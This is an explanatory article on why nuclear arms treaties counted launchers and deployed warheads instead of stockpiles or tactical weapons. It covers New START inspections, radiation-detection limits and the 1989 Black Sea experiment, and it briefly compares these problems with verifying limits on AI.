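# Why arms treaties left nuclear stockpiles and tactical weapons unlimited, and what this implies for limits on AI

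## What a nuclear arsenal contains and which part treaties limited

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a treaty catalogue for the US Congress, lists its aims as making war less likely, limiting its violence if it comes, and lowering the cost of preparing for it. Between 1972 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed seven agreements that limited offensive nuclear forces. The early ones capped missile launchers and bombers. Those from the 1990s on also capped the warheads for those missiles and bombers. No agreement capped either country's total number of warheads or limited the short-range nuclear weapons that both kept in storage.

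The usual explanation is that a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a warhead stored in a bunker. Negotiators therefore relied on a proxy, something outsiders could observe and count in place of what the parties cared about. People who want international limits on AI face a similar choice. The file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model is as invisible from outside as a stored warhead, while the data centres that train and run models are large, visible buildings.

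### The parts of an arsenal

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A missile or aircraft, called a delivery vehicle, carries it to the target, and a launcher (a silo, a submarine tube or a vehicle) fires the missile. A country can own far more warheads than its missiles carry on any given day, so a count of its nuclear weapons is hard to interpret without knowing which warheads it includes.

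Deployed warheads are those ready for use. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, count warheads as deployed if they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The United States has about 1,370 on ballistic missiles. About 400 of these are on land-based intercontinental missiles, one on each, and about 970 are on submarines.

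About 300 American cruise missiles and bombs are stored at bomber bases, where crews could load them onto aircraft. Kristensen and Korda count these weapons as deployed. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, instead counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many weapons were stored nearby. Treaty totals and independent estimates therefore differ even when nobody disputes the facts.

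Stored warheads, or reserves, sit in central depots and need some preparation before use, such as the installation of components. Many could be loaded onto missiles that now carry fewer warheads than they can hold. The United States assigns about 600 W78 warheads to 200 of its land-based missiles. Each of those missiles can carry up to three but now carries one, which leaves about 400 W78s in storage. The Trident missiles on American submarines can carry eight warheads and usually carry four or five. Moving warheads from storage back onto missiles is called uploading, and it would let either country enlarge its deployed force without building new weapons.

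Non-strategic weapons, also called tactical weapons, are used with shorter-range delivery systems, and the strategic arms treaties don't cover them. The United States has about 200, all B61-12 gravity bombs, with 100 to 120 of them at air bases in Europe. Russia has many more, and of more kinds. Kristensen and Korda estimate 767 for the navy, 488 for the air force, 307 for air, coastal and missile defence, and 232 for the army. Most of the Russian delivery systems are dual-capable, so they can also carry conventional warheads. The Russian government and Western intelligence sources both say the nuclear warheads for these systems are normally in storage, though some of the depots are close to operational bases. The difference between "deployed" and "stored" is small here, since an American bomb in a vault at a European air base counts as deployed while a Russian warhead in a depot near an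 airfield counts as stored.

Retired warheads have left military service but remain largely intact while they await dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the American backlog shrank by 135 warheads during 2025, to 1,342. At that pace, clearing it would take another ten years. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated page of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the Russian pace at 50 to 200 warheads a year. Retirement can be reversed, and Britain will probably return some of the retired warheads among its 105 in storage to its usable stockpile. Dismantlement also leaves some components intact. The United States still holds roughly 20,000 plutonium cores, most of them from warheads that it has taken apart.

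The stockpile is every warhead in military custody, deployed or stored. The total inventory is the stockpile plus retired warheads. The two are now moving in opposite directions. The world's total inventory has fallen from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,187 in January 2026, and it is still falling because the United States and Russia keep dismantling retired weapons. The world's stockpiles, the part that militaries could use, grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745.

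### Present-day arsenals

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 and divides deployed and stored warheads by type. The figure for American strategic warheads in storage was calculated by subtraction from their totals.

| Warheads, January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed on ballistic missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 | about 34 |
| At bomber bases | 300 | 200 | – |
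| Non-strategic, at operational bases | 100–120 | – | – |
| Strategic, in storage | about 1,830 | 810 | 586 |
| Non-strategic, in storage | 80–100 | 1,794 | – |
| **Stockpile** | **3,700** | **4,400** | **620** |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 | – |
| **Total inventory** | **5,042** | **5,420** | **620** |

The Chinese column has no non-strategic row because China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, although the US military classes its medium- and intermediate-range missiles as non-strategic. China's deployed figure is the least certain in the table because it rests partly on what US officials have privately told the researchers about submarine patrols. Of the three countries, only China has more launchers than warheads. Kristensen and Korda count 867 Chinese launchers and bombers for 620 warheads, so a treaty that counted launchers would overstate China's arsenal,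 while it would understate those of the United States and Russia.

The FAS page gives the same totals for all three countries, but largely the same researchers produce both sets of figures, so the match doesn't independently confirm them. Official statements are a better check. The US government declassified its stockpile figure for September 2023, which was 3,748 warheads, and the estimate of 3,700 allows for later retirements. For Russia, the only check is foreign intelligence. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that the Russian stockpile held about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them for strategic forces. Kristensen and Korda estimate 4,400, with 2,606 for strategic forces.

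The two strategic figures are almost identical, so nearly the whole gap of 200 warheads comes from non-strategic weapons, which Correll puts at about 2,000 and Kristensen and Korda at 1,794. Kristensen and Korda also raised their estimate of the Russian stockpile by 91 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026, largely because they reassessed the non-strategic forces. Analysts could base the strategic estimate on years of treaty declarations, but they never had such declarations for non-strategic weapons.

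### How much New START covered

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. That ceiling equals 42 per cent of the American stockpile in the table (1,550 of 3,700) and 35 per cent of the Russian stockpile (1,550 of 4,400). At the ceiling, some 2,150 American and 2,850 Russian warheads in military custody were under no numerical limit. If retired warheads are included, the ceiling equals 31 per cent of the total American inventory and 29 per cent of the Russian.

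The American figure of 42 per cent somewhat overstates the treaty's coverage because of the bomber rule. If we include only the warheads on ballistic missiles, which New START counted one by one, the treaty covered about 37 per cent of the American stockpile and 36 per cent of the Russian one. The Russian share is based on an estimate of 1,596 warheads on missiles, slightly above the legal ceiling of 1,550. Kristensen and Korda think that Russia reduced the loads on its missiles to stay within the limit, so the excess probably comes from the roughness of the estimate and is weak evidence of a breach. By either calculation, well over half of each country's usable warheads lay outside the treaty.

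### What each treaty limited

New START, the last of the seven agreements, shared its gaps with earlier ones. In the table below, "strategic missiles" means intercontinental missiles on land and ballistic missiles on submarines.

| Agreement (year signed) | What it limited | Status | Stored or tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for strategic missiles | Expired in 1977 | Neither |
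| SALT II (1979) | Strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers | Never entered into force | Neither |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all of which it banned | Ended by US withdrawal in August 2019 | Neither; the owners could keep the warheads |
| START I (1991) | Strategic missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them | In force 1994–2009 | Neither |
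| START II (1993) | Deployed strategic warheads; it also banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles | Never entered into force | Neither |
| Moscow Treaty, or SORT (2002) | Deployed strategic warheads | In force 2003–2011 | Neither |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | In force 2011–2026 | Neither |

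The last column has the same entry in every row, but two of the entries are easy to misread. The INF Treaty (for "intermediate-range nuclear forces") eliminated a whole class of shorter-range missiles, so it is the one agreement that reached below the strategic level. It required the two countries to destroy missiles and launchers, but the owner could first remove a missile's nuclear device and keep it. New START's limit of 800 included "non-deployed" launchers and bombers, such as an empty silo or an aircraft under repair, but not warheads in depots.

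Unlike the other treaties, the Moscow Treaty set a range for deployed warheads (1,700 to 2,200 on each side) but no limit on launchers. The Congressional Research Service calls it "less detailed" than START II, the treaty it replaced. It had no inspections of its own, and the two countries relied on those of START I until that treaty expired in 2009.

Even where limits applied, the Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to significantly change the nuclear forces it had already planned, according to the Congressional Research Service. On that reading, much of their value lay in the negotiations, which were often one of the few channels between Washington and Moscow. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced no plans for arms-control talks at their November summit, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin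 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The vocabulary of verification

Verification means gathering evidence of whether a party is keeping to an agreement and judging that evidence. The judging is often harder. For example, a photograph may show a new silo, but whether a government concludes that the silo breaks a limit depends on the treaty's definitions and on how much doubt the government will accept.

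States gather some of the evidence by national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. These require no visit to the other country and work well on large things that stay in one place, but they may not show whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. For example, the US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, but there is still no public evidence of whether any of them carries a nuclear warhead.

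In an on-site inspection, one party's inspectors visit the other party's facilities under rules that set the number of visits, how much notice the host gets, and what the inspectors may look at. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, though the pandemic halted them in 2020, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). On some visits, inspectors could choose a particular missile and check how many warheads it carried, which they could not have learned from satellites.

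Inspectors usually start from a declaration, a list in which a party states what it has and where. They can ask whether the list is correct, meaning that what the party declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the party declared everything. The terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. Suppose Russia wanted to check the American figure of 3,748 warheads. To confirm that the figure was correct, it would need evidence that 3,748 objects in American depots really were nuclear warheads. To confirm that it was complete, Russia would also need evidence that there was no 3,749th in a depot the Americans had left off the list, and unlimited access to every listed depot would not provide that evidence.

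Satellites helped considerably in checking that countries had declared all their strategic missiles, because a country with a secret force of intercontinental missiles would also have to hide silos, bases or submarines. New START did not require either country to declare warheads in storage, so there was no such declaration to check for completeness.

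## How launchers came to stand for warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers without help from the other side. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that they checked the earliest limits only with satellites and, presumably, spies. The SALT I Interim Agreement limited only launchers, so each country could choose how many warheads to put on a missile. Both countries then put several warheads on many of their missiles, so the number of deployed warheads kept rising until the mid-1980s, according to *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2023).

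START I and New START closed part of this gap. They still counted launchers, but they also assigned a number of warheads to each one.

### From a silo to a warhead total

American analysts estimating how many warheads Russia could fire from its silos can find the silos in satellite photographs. New START barred each country from interfering with the other's satellites. Under the treaty, a new silo counted as a launcher once its owner first installed and closed the door, according to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

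The analysts then identify the missile. START I and New START required each country to declare the number, types and locations of its missiles, so the analysts had a list to compare with the photographs. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, inspectors on site could measure a missile and accept it as the declared type if its dimensions were within 3 per cent of the declared ones. Each missile also carried a permanent identifying mark that inspectors could read.

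Next, the analysts need a warhead count for each missile. START I set one number for each type of missile, regardless of how many warheads an individual missile carried. For example, every Trident D-5 on an American submarine counted as eight warheads, though Pifer (2010) points out in *New START* that by 2010 most or all of them carried fewer. This rule made inspections simple because, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START I inspectors only checked that a missile carried no more than the number for its type.

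For a new type of missile, START I based the number of warheads partly on the missile's throw-weight, which is roughly the weight it can send towards a target, and on the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle the country had flight-tested on it. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. In many cases, the assigned number had to be at least 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of that reentry vehicle, rounded down. So if a missile could throw 2,000 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle weighed 150 kilograms, it would count as at least five warheads, because 800 divided by 150 is about 5.3.

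These rules overcounted. In the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, they attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which actually had about 2,200. They attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, which most analysts thought had 2,600 to 2,700. An overcount is safe for the country doing the checking, but it penalises a country that takes warheads off its missiles and keeps the missiles, as the United States had done. New START therefore counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile.

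The last step is to add up the warheads and compare the total with the limit. A country with 300 missiles carrying one warhead each, 200 missiles carrying four each, and 50 bombers would have 300 + 800 + 50 = 1,150 warheads under New START, within the limit of 1,550. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead for two reasons. Neither country kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers day to day, so an actual count would have been zero, and both regarded slow aircraft as poor weapons for a surprise attack.

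### What makes a launcher a good proxy

A good proxy has six properties:

- Outsiders can see it from a distance.
- It is large.
- It is slow and costly to build, so a country can't add many before others notice.
- It is hard to disguise as something else.
- The weapon can't do the harm that the treaty is about without it.
- Outsiders can count it without learning secrets that the owner needs to keep.

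Silos meet all six conditions. Submarines come close. They hide at sea, but they are built in shipyards and return to port, and each has a fixed number of launch tubes. Mobile missiles, which are carried on trucks, meet fewer.

| Property | Silo | Submarine | Mobile missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Always, and always in the same place | In port and in the shipyard | Only when out of its shelter |
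| Large | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it fits inside a building |
| Slow and costly to build | Yes | Yes | Less so, and the work happens indoors |
| Hard to disguise | Yes | Yes | Less so |
| Needed to deliver the warhead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countable without exposing secrets | Yes | Yes, without revealing patrol routes | Partly, since its safety depends on nobody knowing where it is |

The last row poses a problem for mobile missiles. As Pifer explains, a missile that moves around is hard to find and so more likely to survive an attack, which gives both countries less reason to strike first in a crisis. Requiring Russia to show where its mobile missiles were at all times would have removed that advantage. START I instead let American inspectors count the missiles as they came out of the gate of the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built them. The treaty also limited warheads on mobile land-based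 missiles to 1,100.

New START dropped both the factory monitoring and the separate limit. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left a factory, so that American satellites could watch for it. At a mobile-missile base, inspectors could also ask to look inside one shelter that the Russians had declared empty. If fewer than half of a base's missiles were there when the inspectors arrived in the country, they could go to another base or leave without using up one of their yearly inspections.

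Pifer thought this was enough, partly because the United States had watched Russian mobile missiles for 20 years and partly because Russia seemed likely to deploy fewer launchers than the treaty allowed. Both points are reasonable, but they rest on a judgement about Russia's intentions, and satellites would give much less warning of a change of plan with mobile missiles than with silos.

Launcher limits can also fail when a weapon doesn't need the counted launcher to do harm. A limit on silos, for example, doesn't cover a weapon that reaches the other country by another route. Evans (2021), in *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START*, argues that Russia exploited New START's definitions to field strategically important weapons that did not automatically count. He lists intercontinental cruise missiles and torpedoes among the weapons that a successor treaty should cover. Counting launchers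 fails for short-range weapons because the same launcher can fire conventional or nuclear warheads, so the count doesn't show whether there are any nuclear warheads.

### The upper bound on ready warheads

Launcher counts are useful even when nobody can look inside a missile. Multiply the number of launchers of each type by the most warheads that type can carry, then add up the results:

deployed missile warheads ≤ (launchers of type 1 × maximum load of type 1) + (launchers of type 2 × maximum load of type 2) + …

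For example, if a country has 100 silos, each built for a missile with up to three warheads, it can have at most 300 warheads ready to fire from them. The number of silos doesn't limit the stockpile, because the country doesn't need another silo to store another warhead. Satellite photographs would look the same whether the missiles carried 100 warheads or 300, and whether the country had no spare warheads in a bunker or 5,000.

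The bound holds only if observers have found every launcher, which is why the properties in the table matter, and each launcher fires only one missile in the period that matters. New START addressed the second condition by banning systems for reloading launchers quickly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. That ban and the limit on empty launchers made spare missiles in storage less important, because a missile can't be fired without a launcher.

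The maximum load must also be right. Countries watch each other's missile flight tests with radar and other sensors. START I also required each side to leave most of its telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test) unencrypted, which helped the other side tell whether it was testing a new type of missile or adding warheads to an old one. New START dropped most of this requirement because its inspectors could count the warheads on the missiles directly.

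Launcher counts can give a very loose upper bound on the number of warheads in a real force. In 2010 the United States planned to keep at least 400 Minuteman III missiles, which can carry three warheads each, and up to 336 Tridents, which counted as eight warheads each under START I. The bound is therefore (400 × 3) + (336 × 8) = 3,888 warheads, about two and a half times New START's limit of 1,550. Pifer estimated that the United States could add warheads to its deployed force and go from the treaty limit to perhaps more than 3,000 within months.

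New START's cap of 800 launchers and bombers was meant to limit how far either country could expand its arsenal if it broke out of the treaty. But to know whether the other had deployed 1,550 warheads or closer to 3,000, a country had to look at the missiles themselves.

### Counting warheads under covers

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, up to ten of which could be at bases for deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors needed to count the reentry vehicles, but the owner wanted to hide their shape, so the treaty let the owner cover each one.

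An inspection of a silo missile went roughly as follows.

1. **The inspectors name a base.** They do this within four hours of arriving in the country. Within an hour of that deadline, the host has to stop moving missiles off the base, opening silo doors or starting work on warheads.
2. **The host states its numbers.** When the team reaches the base, the host hands over a written list that gives the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile there.
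3. **The inspectors choose a missile.** The host has already committed itself to a number for every missile, so it can't adjust the number to fit the choice.
4. **They confirm that it is the right silo.** They compare its coordinates with the declared ones, using a satellite receiver that the host supplies and the inspectors have already tested and sealed.
5. **They watch the silo open.** From no more than 50 metres away, they keep the silo in view while the host opens it, and check that nothing entering or leaving the area contains reentry vehicles.
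6. **The host prepares the front of the missile.** It may take the front section, the part that holds the warheads, to a separate room and put on the covers in private. The inspectors search the room beforehand, then watch or seal every exit.
7. **They count.** Each inspector gets up to 15 minutes to look at the covered objects from no more than five metres away, and checks the number against the list.
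8. **They search the room again.** This confirms that the host didn't take a reentry vehicle off the missile and leave it nearby.

The inspectors learn how many covered objects there are and roughly how big they could be, but not what a warhead looks like or how it works.

This depends on the covers hiding the design without being bulky enough to hide an extra warhead. The treaty allowed inspectors to measure rigid covers before the host fitted them, but they could only look at the general shape of soft covers. The problem had already come up under START I. The Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) describes a demonstration the United States held to settle concerns about whether inspectors could confirm that a Trident II carried no more than eight reentry vehicles. Another statement published by the department records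 that Russia would add measurements and seals to inspections of its SS-25 mobile missile, to confirm that its crews had fitted the cover correctly. Both disputes were about the covers, and the two countries dealt with them by adding procedures, without asking to see a bare warhead.

Some objects on the front of a missile aren't warheads, such as decoys and ballast. If the host said an object wasn't nuclear, it had to convince the inspectors, and it could use a neutron detector to do so. The detector first measured the background radiation, and the threshold was the background count plus four times its square root. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold would be 100 + (4 × 10) = 140. If the reading for the object was 140 or less, the inspectors recorded it as non-nuclear. Random variation in the background would rarely push a reading above that.

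The treaty used the detector only to show that an object was not a warhead. Nobody had to prove that the other covered objects were nuclear, because the *New START Treaty* counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, including any with conventional explosives. Pifer notes that this rule avoided a far more intrusive system for telling nuclear and conventional warheads apart. The rule also made New START's warhead limit a count by proxy, since inspectors counted reentry vehicles.

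Ten inspections a year cover only a small share of a country's missiles, but they would make large-scale cheating risky. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random inspections would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the chance would rise to about 96 per cent over three years. A country could probably get away with overloading a single missile, but that would add only a few warheads. Pifer describes the aim as finding any militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it.

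Baker finds no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and says that they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, but it wouldn't include violations that nobody detected. The inspections also did not outlast good relations. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. Without inspections, the United States could still count silos and submarines, but it could no longer directly check how many warheads the missiles carried.

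Even when inspections were running, the method couldn't be used at a storage depot because each step relied on a launcher. Inspectors used launchers to decide where to look and which missile to check, then compared what they saw with the number declared for that missile. The access rules were also built around missiles. At a missile base, inspectors could generally look inside a container or building only if it was large enough to hold a missile, a missile's first stage or a mobile launcher. A crate that could hold a warhead but none of these was normally off limits, except around the missile under inspection, where inspectors had to rule out a hidden reentry vehicle.

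## Why stored warheads cannot be counted from outside

Without launchers to start from, an outside observer counting the warheads in a depot would have to see them or detect their radiation. The two countries would also have to agree on which objects count as warheads, and the owner would have to accept the other side learning where they are.

### Small objects that move easily

Warhead designs are secret, so physicists outside the weapons programmes work with simplified models. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint American and Soviet study, modelled a fission bomb, which can be a weapon by itself or the trigger of a larger thermonuclear one. A hollow ball of plutonium or uranium sits inside a neutron reflector, a layer of heavy metal called a tamper, a thick layer of high explosive and an aluminium case. The whole bomb is a sphere about 42 centimetres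 across with 4 kilograms of plutonium, or about 46 centimetres across with 12 kilograms of uranium. A complete thermonuclear warhead is larger than its trigger but still fits easily in a truck.

Size and mobility are major obstacles to tracking individual warheads, according to *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022), a study of how a treaty might limit short-range warheads in Europe. A convoy could take a warhead to another depot in a day. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025), a proposal for tracking warheads through coded records, notes that satellites can detect such movements but can't show whether the weapons are nuclear or conventional.

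### What plutonium and uranium emit

As far as Fetter and colleagues knew, every nuclear weapon contains at least several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. Both metals are radioactive, and a detector several metres away can pick up the neutrons and gamma rays they produce.

Most of the neutrons come from plutonium-240, an impurity whose nuclei often split without any outside trigger. Weapon-grade plutonium is about 93 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240. One kilogram of it emits about 56,000 neutrons a second, about 55,000 of them from plutonium-240. One kilogram of weapon-grade uranium emits fewer than two a second. Some neutrons split other nuclei on their way out, which releases more neutrons, so the model weapon with 4 kilograms of plutonium emits about 400,000 a second.

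Gamma rays are high-energy photons whose energies are characteristic of the material that emitted them. A precise detector can therefore distinguish plutonium-239 or uranium-235 from, for example, granite. But heavy metals absorb gamma rays, so the number that escape depends heavily on the warhead's design. In several of the warhead models, the strongest gamma signal came from uranium-238, much of it in the tamper around the core.

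The table gives results for four versions of the model weapon. Depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, is almost entirely uranium-238. The ranges are for one hour of counting. The lower figure is for a hand-held detector of about 10 kilograms, and the higher figure is for a transportable detector of about 100 kilograms.

| Core | Tamper | Neutrons emitted per second | Range using neutrons | Range using gamma rays |
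|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Tungsten | 30 | 0.4–0.9 m | 0.4–0.6 m |
| Uranium | Depleted uranium | 1,400 | 2–6 m | 20–40 m |
| Plutonium | Tungsten | 400,000 | 40–110 m | 1–4 m |
| Plutonium | Depleted uranium | 400,000 | 40–110 m | 15–30 m |

The weapon in the first row is almost undetectable from outside its case. Fetter and colleagues chose it as a worst case and doubted that either arsenal contained anything like it, though they thought a country could probably design one. They considered the neutron figures for plutonium weapons reliable to within about a factor of two. The gamma figures are rough lower bounds, because small design changes, such as a thin uranium case, could make the range several times greater.

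### Why the range is so short

Radiation spreads out as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Meanwhile, the natural background, which for neutrons comes from cosmic rays, stays about the same. The distance at which a warhead's neutrons only equal the background is

r = √(S ÷ 4πb)

where S is the number of neutrons the warhead emits per second and b is the background per square metre per second. With S = 400,000 and a typical b of 50, r is about 25 metres. At 100 metres the warhead adds only about 6 per cent to the background.

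Counting for longer extends a detector's range only slowly. The signal grows in proportion to time, while random fluctuations in the background grow with the square root of time, so the range grows only with the fourth root of the counting time. Doubling the range takes 16 times as long. By this formula, a detector that can find a plutonium weapon at 110 metres in an hour would need more than nine months to find it at one kilometre. In practice it would never succeed, because air absorbs neutrons over such distances and the background would not stay constant for nine months. Satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up, so they can't count warheads on the ground by their radiation.

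These detection limits have hardly changed since 1990. According to *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026), an explainer from the Russian news outlet Meduza, a warhead's radiation becomes barely distinguishable from background at 10 to 20 metres, depending on the material. Better instruments can identify a weak signal more reliably, but they can't increase the radiation a warhead emits.

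The owner can also weaken the signal. Fetter and colleagues calculated that hiding a plutonium weapon from a hand-held detector one metre away for one minute would take a layer of lithium hydride 20 centimetres thick, weighing at least 300 kilograms. Hiding it from the larger detector for ten minutes would take at least a tonne. That is too much extra weight for a missile, but not for a storage room. The owner could instead remove nearly all the plutonium-240, which they thought would cost one to several million dollars per warhead.

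Shielding works in practice too. According to Meduza, ABC News journalists shipped about 7 kilograms of depleted uranium in a container through the Port of New York in 2002. Shielded depleted uranium has a radiation signature much like that of the enriched uranium in bombs. Customs officers flagged the container as high-risk and screened it, but their equipment missed the uranium.

An inspector can get a stronger signal by firing neutrons at a suspected warhead and detecting the extra neutrons from the nuclei they split. This can reveal an all-uranium weapon, which emits almost nothing by itself. But the radiation weakens on the way in and again on the way out, so the signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. Fetter and colleagues estimated a detection range of 3 to 16 metres, depending on the detector and the counting time. The beam could also endanger people nearby.

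Longer ranges may be possible in space. Areg Danagoulian, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed using a small satellite to detect the neutrons that high-energy protons knock out of a warhead aboard another satellite. He calculates that this would take about a week from four kilometres away, or an hour from one kilometre. The method can't detect warheads in depots, because it relies on protons trapped in the Earth's radiation belts.

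### The Black Sea experiment

Scientists tested remote detection on a real warhead on 5 July 1989. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, took teams to the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The ship carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile, and the Soviet navy had removed the others. Sea-launched cruise missiles had become a major obstacle in the START negotiations, partly because the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical.

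In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011), who organised the American side, recalls that Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away detectors could find a warhead. One senior geochemist claimed that they could do so from kilometres away, and the head of the Soviet group that worked on the 1990 calculations wanted to show that this was wrong. According to Cochran, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory strenuously objected to lending a warhead for the experiment, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, ordered it anyway.

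The teams brought seven types of detector.

| Detector | Where it was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American high-purity germanium detector (gamma rays) | On the launch tube, about 0.7 m from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Three other portable detectors (gamma rays) | Carried by hand | Less precise, and added little |
| Soviet sodium iodide detector on a truck (gamma rays) | On a vessel alongside the cruiser | Picked up radiation from the ship's steel but not the warhead |
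| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on a truck | On shore | Did not detect the warhead |
| Soviet helium-3 detectors (neutrons) | In helicopters about 30 m and 76 m from the ship | Found the part of the ship where the missile was |

The American team was allowed to record for ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. By adding "calibration" periods, they collected about 24 minutes of data. The detector recorded 393 counts a second above the warhead, 36 on an empty launch tube about three metres away, and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away, where nearly all the counts were background.

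Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) calculated from these data, in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, that they could have identified the uranium and plutonium from about four metres above the warhead. Measuring only total radiation would in theory have worked at 13 to 20 metres, but the background varied by about a factor of two across the ship, which cut the range to between two and five metres. A larger detector or a longer count would not have helped, because the team would still not have known the background at each spot.

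The helicopters did better. According to the Soviet team's own report, *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990), the team recorded a detection only when the count exceeded the background by three standard deviations. At 30 metres, the reading near the missile was 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it was 2.9, against 2.7. If the signal had fallen with the square of the distance and the two helicopters' detectors were equally sensitive, the reading at 76 metres should have been about 1.1. Chance therefore probably contributed to the detection at that distance. The system's designers gave its range as 100 to 150 metres, which this result does little to support.

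The same report describes flights in 1978 and 1979 in which the Soviet navy used the system to detect nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean, including the aircraft carrier *America*. This claim comes from the system's developers, but if it is accurate, it is the best evidence that remote detection can work without the owner's cooperation.

Warheads are also much easier to detect on a ship at sea than in a depot. The missile on the *Slava* stood above deck with no shielding, and the Soviet hosts told the Americans which tube held it. The helicopter team could distinguish two warheads only if the distance between them was at least about the distance from the helicopter to the ship. From 30 metres away, two warheads side by side in a bunker would register as one source. Signal strength wouldn't give a count, because one lightly shielded warhead could produce the same reading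 as several heavily shielded ones. After the experiment, scientists from both countries agreed that their techniques would make it very difficult to find warheads that were shielded, stored near a nuclear reactor or made without uranium-232 or plutonium-240.

### When an assembly counts as a warhead

Even an inspector with a good detector, standing next to an object, could show only that it contained plutonium or uranium. Whether that makes it a warhead depends on the treaty's definition. Pomper and colleagues think a universal definition may be hard to write because owners regularly replace parts of their warheads and configurations differ greatly. New START's rule of counting reentry vehicles doesn't settle whether an object in storage is a warhead.

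Suppose a treaty limits each country to 3,000 warheads and defines a warhead as a complete, working weapon. A country with 3,500 could comply by removing one component from each of 500 weapons and keeping the components in the next building. A broader definition, such as any object with a plutonium core, would cover those 500 weapons but also the roughly 20,000 separate cores in American storage.

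An intermediate rule might count any assembly that contains both a core and high explosive. The parties would still have to decide whether retired warheads count, when during dismantlement a weapon stops being a warhead, and how an inspector could confirm that the explosive is there. A treaty that tracked warheads by serial number would also need a rule for whether a repaired warhead counts as the same one if technicians replaced the part that carried its number.

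Each choice of definition favours one country or the other, since American and Russian short-range arsenals differ a good deal in types and numbers. A definition written around the American B61 bomb might be a poor fit for Russian torpedoes, depth charges and missile warheads.

### What the owners keep secret

Warhead design, composition and capabilities are among the most closely held secrets of the nuclear powers, according to Pomper and colleagues, and movements of warheads raise the most sensitive security concerns. Design information could help a rival improve its own weapons or defences, or help another country build its first bomb. Thieves or an enemy could reach a warhead in transit more easily than one in its bunker.

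The scientists on the *Slava* disagreed with the weapons laboratories about how much a detector can reveal of a warhead's design. The American team tried to work out the design from its measurements, but many designs fit the data equally well, containing anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium. The team concluded that a short measurement from a few positions wouldn't reveal sensitive details. The Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Cochran also heard that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the data with a library of American designs and concluded that the warhead was a two-stage weapon using highly enriched uranium.

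Cochran thought this did not harm Soviet security, and he may be right. But it took only 24 minutes of data from one portable detector, and the Livermore scientists had a resource the original team lacked. A government that lets foreign detectors near its warheads has to consider what the other country's weapon designers could learn from the readings. Engineers have since worked on ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing the measurement.

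Any access would have to be mutual, as Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, points out in her foreword to Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*. If American inspectors can open a container in a Russian depot, Russian inspectors can open one at an American base. She expects the US Air Force and Navy to reject measures that slow their operations too much, and the US government as a whole to reject measures that reveal too much about its warheads.

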